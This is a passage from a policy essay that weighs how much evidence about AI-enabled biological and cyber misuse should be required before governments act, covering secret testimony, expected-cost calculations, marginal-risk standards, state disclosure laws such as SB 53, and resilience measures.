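Some claims are based partly on evidence the public cannot see. In 2023 Amodei told the Senate that within two to three years AI could "greatly widen the range of actors" able to carry out a large biological attack. Ball complained that Amodei said Anthropic had done deeper research but could not share it. The House chairs relied partly on classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex.

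When the evidence for a claim is kept secret, outsiders have to treat the claim as testimony. They can ask whether the speaker was in a position to know, has been right about similar matters, and would suffer if the claim proved false. They can also ask whether the need for secrecy explains every omission, since the number of volunteers in a study and the size of the effect would seldom help an attacker. If the speaker withholds even these figures, a reader can reasonably conclude that someone competent was worried, but not that the effect was large.

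Agreement among several speakers adds little if they all rely on the same source. If one reliable witness's testimony favours a claim by 3 to 1, testimony from three witnesses with separate evidence would favour it by 27 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3), but three people repeating the same secret briefing would still favour it by only about 3 to 1. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim relied mainly on one defector, known as Curveball, whom the CIA had not interviewed. Investigators found no such laboratories after the invasion, and the defector later admitted that he had lied.

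The same caution applies when a claim is repeated in public. Five articles about Anthropic's September report count as one piece of evidence. Ball found that papers on AI and biological weapons often cited other papers that gave no evidence. Expert surveys can also have this weakness. Bettelheim and Owens report that 70 per cent of more than 100 national security experts thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Some of these experts may have seen separate intelligence, but others may have read the same company reports. The question also combined a claim about the present with a forecast, so the figure does not show how many thought the risk had already risen.

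Independent access lets the public rely on evaluators who have less to gain than the companies do. The public can't repeat AISI's cyber tests of the Astra models, but AISI did not build the models and could have reported that they failed. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins told Axios that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. At the time, companies consulted federal officials voluntarily. The plan that Sacks calls capture includes independent audits and evaluators inside the companies, and both measures would make it easier to find out whether the companies are exaggerating.

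Access helps less if the company controls what evaluators see. Gupta and Reddie warn that evaluators who depend on a company's own systems may test what the company finds convenient. Evaluators should be able to choose the tests, see the raw results and publish any disagreement. Members of both parties could read any classified annex and state separately whether it supports the public conclusions.

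The House chairs' main cyber claim, that Zhipu's downloadable model is comparable to Mythos Preview, can be checked without classified material. AISI could run Zhipu's model on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview took over in 3 of its first 10 attempts. If Zhipu's model failed all 30 attempts with the same tools and budget, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

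### Signs a reader can check

A reader who cannot run such a test can still check whether a claim specifies who the attacker is, what AI is being compared with, when the danger is supposed to arrive, and what result would change the speaker's mind. The table applies this check to the wording of four claims.

| Claim | Attacker | Baseline | Date | Result that would change the speaker's mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
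| Amodei, 2023: AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large biological attack | Not specified | Number able to do so in 2023, not given | Two to three years | Not given |
| June 2026 letter: the lack of knowledge that holds attackers back may erode | "Bad actors" | Past attackers' knowledge | None | Not given |
| House chairs, 2026: Zhipu's model builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview | Not needed for a capability claim | Mythos Preview | September 2026 | Not given, but a test could refute it |
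| Sacks, 2026: alarm about AI is becoming a panic | None | None | September 2026 | Not given |

The three years in Amodei's prediction ended in mid-2026. He did not define "greatly", so believers can cite the newest models' scores and sceptics can cite the 2025 laboratory trial. He could have predicted that at least 15 per cent of novices with a model would complete that trial's three core tasks by mid-2026, and said that he would stop using novices as an argument for restrictions if fewer than 8 per cent did. Sacks could say how much novices' success would have to rise, in a repeat of the trial with current models, to persuade him that the alarm was not a panic.

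## How much evidence is needed to act

Amodei and Sacks could agree on what a repeat of the laboratory trial would prove and still disagree about what to do before anyone runs it. Deciding whether to believe a claim is different from deciding whether to act on it. Someone who puts the chance of a house fire this year at 1 in 300 does not expect one, but has good reason to buy a $20 smoke alarm and no reason to move out. Likewise, a claim about AI misuse can justify a small precaution even when the evidence is too weak to believe the claim.

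### An expected-cost example

In Righetti's AI scenario, AI adds about $100 billion a year in expected harm. A measure that removed a tenth of that harm would be worth up to $10 billion a year, or up to $100 million a year if the estimate is a hundred times too high. Two people whose estimates of the danger differ a hundredfold could therefore both support a measure that costs $20 million and both oppose one that costs $15 billion. Their disagreement matters only for measures that cost between $100 million and $10 billion.

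Most people are unsure which estimate to accept. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the $100 billion figure is right and a 90 per cent chance that it is a hundred times too high. The measure's expected benefit is 0.1 × $10 billion + 0.9 × $100 million, or $1.09 billion a year. The measure is therefore a good investment at $500 million a year, even though the official thinks it will probably cost five times its benefit.

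The assumption that a measure removes a tenth of the harm also needs evidence. If attackers can switch to a downloadable model, safeguards on one company's model might remove only a thousandth of the harm, and even the $100 billion estimate would justify spending no more than $100 million. Besides costing companies money, safeguards can hinder useful work. Anthropic's filters made Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research, and people can die when a medicine is delayed.

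### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The review recommends no particular policy.

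The official's choice illustrates both sides of the dilemma. Suppose the measure costs $500 million a year, and a study will show after one year which estimate of the harm is right.

| Policy | Expected net benefit over five years |
|---|---|
| Adopt the measure now and keep it | $2.95 billion |
| Wait a year, then adopt it only if the high estimate is right | $3.8 billion |
| Adopt it now, then repeal it after a year if the low estimate is right | $4.39 billion |

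A law that the government can repeal is better than waiting, and waiting is better than a permanent law. Governments often fail to repeal rules that don't work, so a legislature might need to write an expiry date into the law. Real studies are also less conclusive than the hypothetical one used here.

Bengio and colleagues also describe "if-then commitments", which specify in advance what someone will do if a condition is met. A government could commit to tightening safeguards if a trial found a large uplift and to relaxing them if a trial ruled one out.

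### Proof of marginal risk first

Some people think governments should restrict AI only after someone has shown how much risk it adds. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, Arvind Narayanan and 15 others called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their book *AI Snake Oil* that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates of future risk.

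This standard protects people from burdensome restrictions that achieve nothing. If attackers can get the same help from a textbook, restricting a chatbot will not stop them. The 2024 article also applied its high standard only to policies that are hard to reverse or burdensome to adopt, so it still allows precautions that are easy to adopt and reverse.

The main difficulty is that evidence of marginal risk may arrive too late. Active Site's trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, and its results could not show whether AI had halved or doubled novices' success. Casper and colleagues add that the 2024 article's milestones, such as research on the marginal risk of each kind of danger, are too vague for anyone to say when researchers have met them. Opponents of a rule could therefore keep asking for more research indefinitely.

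Comparing each model only with its predecessors can also hide a large rise in total risk. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk a model adds beyond "existing models or other technologies". If ten downloadable models in a row each add 10 per cent to the existing risk, the total rises by a factor of 2.6 (1.1¹⁰), though no single release looks important. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with search engines and books in 2022.

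### Precaution against irreversible harm

The main argument for acting before the evidence is complete is that nobody can undo a pandemic. Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence of severe harms. It also accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, and it defers addressing some risks until there is more evidence that AI has the relevant abilities.

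Restrictions on AI can cause irreversible harm, just as misuse can. If a filter delays a vaccine by a year, the deaths the vaccine would have prevented in that year are as irreversible as deaths from an attack. The irreversibility of some harm therefore does not settle which policy is more cautious. It is more useful to ask which decisions people could reverse after learning more.

A company cannot take back a model once it has published the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Bengio and colleagues add that users can more easily remove such a model's safeguards, though these models greatly benefit research and people with few resources.

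Suppose a model would bring $1 billion a year in benefits for five years, but has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous and causing $10 billion a year in harm. Publishing the weights now has an expected value of $2.5 billion ($5 billion minus 5 per cent of $50 billion). Waiting a year for a reliable test, and publishing only if the model is safe, is worth $3.8 billion (95 per cent of $4 billion). If the company offers the model on its own computers during that year and publishes the weights only if it passes the test, the expected value rises to $4.3 billion.

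The calculation assumes that the hosted model is as useful and as dangerous as the published one. Even so, publishing the weights requires stronger evidence of safety than offering the model online, because the company can't respond to a bad result afterwards. The case for delay is weaker if people can already download an equally capable model, since one more would add little risk.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

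Precaution can justify almost anything if people are free to imagine a large enough disaster. Suppose someone claims that a new model has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. That is eight expected deaths, or a loss of about $70 million at the value per life that Righetti uses. If the person says one in a million instead, the loss is $70 billion. No test could distinguish between the two probabilities, so the government's budget would in effect depend on which one the person chose.

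An opponent of restricting a model could also claim, without evidence, a one-in-a-million chance that the restriction will prevent the discovery of a cure that would have saved everyone. A government should therefore give little weight to either side's probabilities when no evidence supports them. It should also ask whether the money spent on restrictions would save more lives elsewhere, for example in preparing for natural epidemics.

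The biological estimates discussed earlier are much larger than this, but they depend heavily on a guess about how many people will try, so they should not be the only reason for a very expensive measure.

### Making developers show that a model is safe

Medicines regulators require a manufacturer to provide evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it, even if no one has proved that it is dangerous. Anthropic applied a similar rule to itself in 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help novices. There is a good argument for this approach, since the developer has the model, the test results and the money to run more tests. The developer would also have less reason to look for problems if ignorance counted in its favour.

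Nobody can prove that a model will never help an attacker. About 3,000 novices would have to attempt a harmless equivalent of a dangerous project with a model's help, and all fail, to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 could complete the real one. At the Active Site trial's cost per person, this comes to about $37 million. A large company could afford that but a small one probably could not, which is one reason critics suspect large companies of wanting rules that require such proof. Several newer models would also come out before the trial ended.

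A rule that requires developers to prove safety is fairer if the government defines a test that a safe model can pass. For example, the government could require a trial in which the whole confidence interval for novices' uplift lies below 5 percentage points. Independent testers should run the trial, because developers under such a rule have a reason to choose easy tests.

### Rules that produce evidence

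Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence makes it more urgent to pass process regulation, which limits how developers work with their AI systems. They accept that it can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with those systems. In the food industry, a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule, while a ban on an ingredient is a substantive one.

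"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 aims for rules that would produce more evidence about AI risks, including registering advanced models, having outsiders assess risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By its count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one. The paper also calls for courts to be able to compare companies' safety records. Lawyers often advise companies against writing down dangers because the documents could help someone sue them, so unless the law requires companies to keep such records, some of the most useful evidence may never exist.

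This position is closer to the marginal-risk standard than the argument between the two sides suggests. All 17 people who wrote the 2024 article also helped write *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). It argues that AI policy needs evidence and that policymakers cannot be relied on to use it without deliberate effort. Bommasani also led *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which helped shape a law that requires companies to disclose more. Both camps can support reporting rules while disagreeing about costly restrictions.

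Casper and colleagues answer the complaint that their rules would burden developers by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already committed to some of the most demanding ones. Another worry is that reports would lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy should want.

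Some process rules are burdensome. Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using a new model to develop the next one limits how they work, but it could burden them far more than a substantive ban on answering a few questions about pathogens. A government should therefore judge a rule by the burden it imposes, not by whether it is procedural or substantive. Reports are also of little use if nobody has decided what finding would lead to action.

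Casper and colleagues warn that existing evidence underrepresents dangers that are hard to measure. In biology, relying on what is easy to measure can also exaggerate the danger. Written tests are the easiest to run, and they suggested much larger benefits for novices than the laboratory trial found.

### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues also fear that companies will use calls for evidence to delay regulation. They present three similar quotations. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the climate sceptic Fred Singer called the science too uncertain to justify "drastic action". In a 2024 letter, members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI bill complained of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks".

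People ask for more evidence both when it is missing and when they want to ignore it, so the similar wording of such requests in the smoking and AI debates proves little. By 1965, large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had concluded that it caused the disease in men. Researchers could count the deaths from smoking, but nobody has recorded a death from a pathogen made with AI's help, so a request for better evidence is more reasonable in the AI case.

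The comparison is stronger when it concerns who controls the evidence. AI companies hold many of the important test results and can choose which to publish. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of several prestigious universities, in which 88 per cent of AI faculty had at some time worked for or received money from large technology companies. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had business affiliations that the article did not list. These ties are a reason to want independent research, but they do not show that any particular conclusion is wrong.

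Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, but Hiscott notes that some AI leaders emphasise the dangers of theirs, and that they may do so partly to gain influence over regulation. Readers therefore have to consider that companies might exaggerate the risk as well as hide it.

The warnings about tobacco and fossil fuels proved right, but the 2008 commission's forecast of an attack by the end of 2013 did not, so it would suggest a different lesson. The ozone layer may be a better comparison, because scientists predicted the damage before they detected it. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing the suspected chemicals in 1978, seven years before researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. Manufacturers had affordable substitutes, so the government did not need certainty to act. However, chemists could test the reactions in a laboratory, while researchers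 cannot run an experiment to find out how many people will want to start a pandemic.

### What the new state laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI bill in 2024, saying that policy should rest on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed a less strict one, SB 53, which mainly makes companies disclose information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, but makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices and lets government bodies check what they say.

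New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The dates below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Reports of serious incidents | Annual independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Within 15 days | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | Not required |
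| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Required | From 2028 |

All three laws require large developers to have safety frameworks, and SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. The main duties of the New York law apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's revenue, so bad publicity may matter more.

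Published frameworks let outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. From 2027, incident reports should help officials tell whether several companies are seeing the same kind of attack. But incident counts are hard to interpret unless companies also report how many people use their models and how they searched for misuse. A report written within 72 hours will often be incomplete, so officials will also need corrections later.

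The Illinois audits will be the first regular outside checks that a state has required. An audit can show whether a company followed its own framework, but a company that promised little could pass easily. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were vague about how much risk was tolerable. Auditors will learn more if they also examine whether the company's tests could have detected a dangerous model.

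AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Singer and colleagues think California still needs better model evaluation and must ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. Better reporting alone will not measure uplift or reveal much about attackers who use downloaded models.

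### Amodei's proposals and the power to block a model

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the 30 November plan that Sacks criticised, proposes going further. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model for biological, cyber and other dangers, and evaluators inside each company would have "roughly employee-like access". Amodei also wants limits on how fast companies use AI to improve AI and on how fast the whole industry advances.

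The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". This power is much broader than the one in a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress earlier in the autumn. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety advocates objected that it would make dangerous models harder to stop.

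The word "imminent" would have set a very demanding standard. In Righetti's AI scenario, a 1 per cent annual chance of an epidemic means 14,000 expected deaths a year, but few people would call an event with a 1 per cent chance imminent. Tests before release can provide evidence about capability and uplift, but they can hardly ever show that a particular attack is about to happen. Under that standard, the government could have strong evidence of danger and still have no power to act.

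"Unacceptable" has the opposite weakness, because officials could apply it to almost any model they disliked. Amodei wants a clearly defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The process would work better if the law also specified what evidence counts, such as a set increase in novices' success or a successful attack on a defended replica of a utility.

Amodei would also keep existing liability law, under which people can sue a company whose carelessness harmed them. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but thinks liability alone gives companies too weak an incentive. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would cause about $22 trillion in losses at Righetti's value per life, far more than any company could pay. A company's owners would lose at most the company, so they have less reason than society does to prevent the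 largest disasters.

None of this is law. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Until that changes, the state laws will probably account for most of the evidence that American companies are legally required to disclose.

### Defences that do not depend on the answer

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience, society's ability to absorb a shock and recover from it, "the most neglected component" of defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when an attacker has one. They made the argument while launching a research organisation that will study resilience, among other subjects, so they have an interest in the conclusion.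 One way to test whether resilience is neglected would be to compare what governments and companies spend on it with what they spend on controlling models.

In 2024, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* already proposed that society should adapt to advanced AI as well as limit dangerous capabilities. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* discusses ways to improve resilience without restricting which models companies can release, and notes that governments have been reluctant to invest in such measures. One likely reason is that voters rarely notice when a disaster has been prevented.

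Resilience can be valuable even if AI adds little danger. Suppose natural epidemics cause $50 billion a year in expected harm, and a $2-billion-a-year programme would reduce the harm from all outbreaks by 5 per cent. The programme would save $7.5 billion a year if AI adds $100 billion to the expected annual harm, and $2.55 billion if AI adds only $1 billion. A safeguard on AI models that costs the same and removes a tenth of the added harm would save $10 billion a year in the first case but only $100 million in the second.

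| Measure | If AI adds a great deal of risk | If AI adds very little |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Stops some novices whom AI has helped | Still stops some trained attackers |
| Faster detection of outbreaks | Limits the damage from an attack | Limits natural epidemics |
| Manual controls and tested backups at utilities | Shortens outages caused by hackers | Shortens outages caused by storms and faults |
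| Regular laboratory trials | Give an early warning | Justify relaxing safeguards |
| Delaying the release of model weights | May prevent an irreversible mistake | Slows useful research for little gain |

The first four measures are worthwhile on either view of AI, provided their benefits outweigh their downsides even on the view that expects less benefit from them. The case for delaying the release of model weights depends much more on which view is right, so it needs more specific evidence.

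Resilience has limits, because most of these defences start working only after an attack has begun. If cases of a new disease double every week, responding two weeks sooner means facing a quarter as many cases, but it does not save the first victims. Vaccine factories and spare grid equipment also take years to build. A temporary restriction on models could provide some of that time, and governments could tie its length to the completion of particular defences. If those defences halved the damage from attacks, a safeguard that removed a tenth of the remaining harm would be worth half as much as before, and keeping it would require new evidence.
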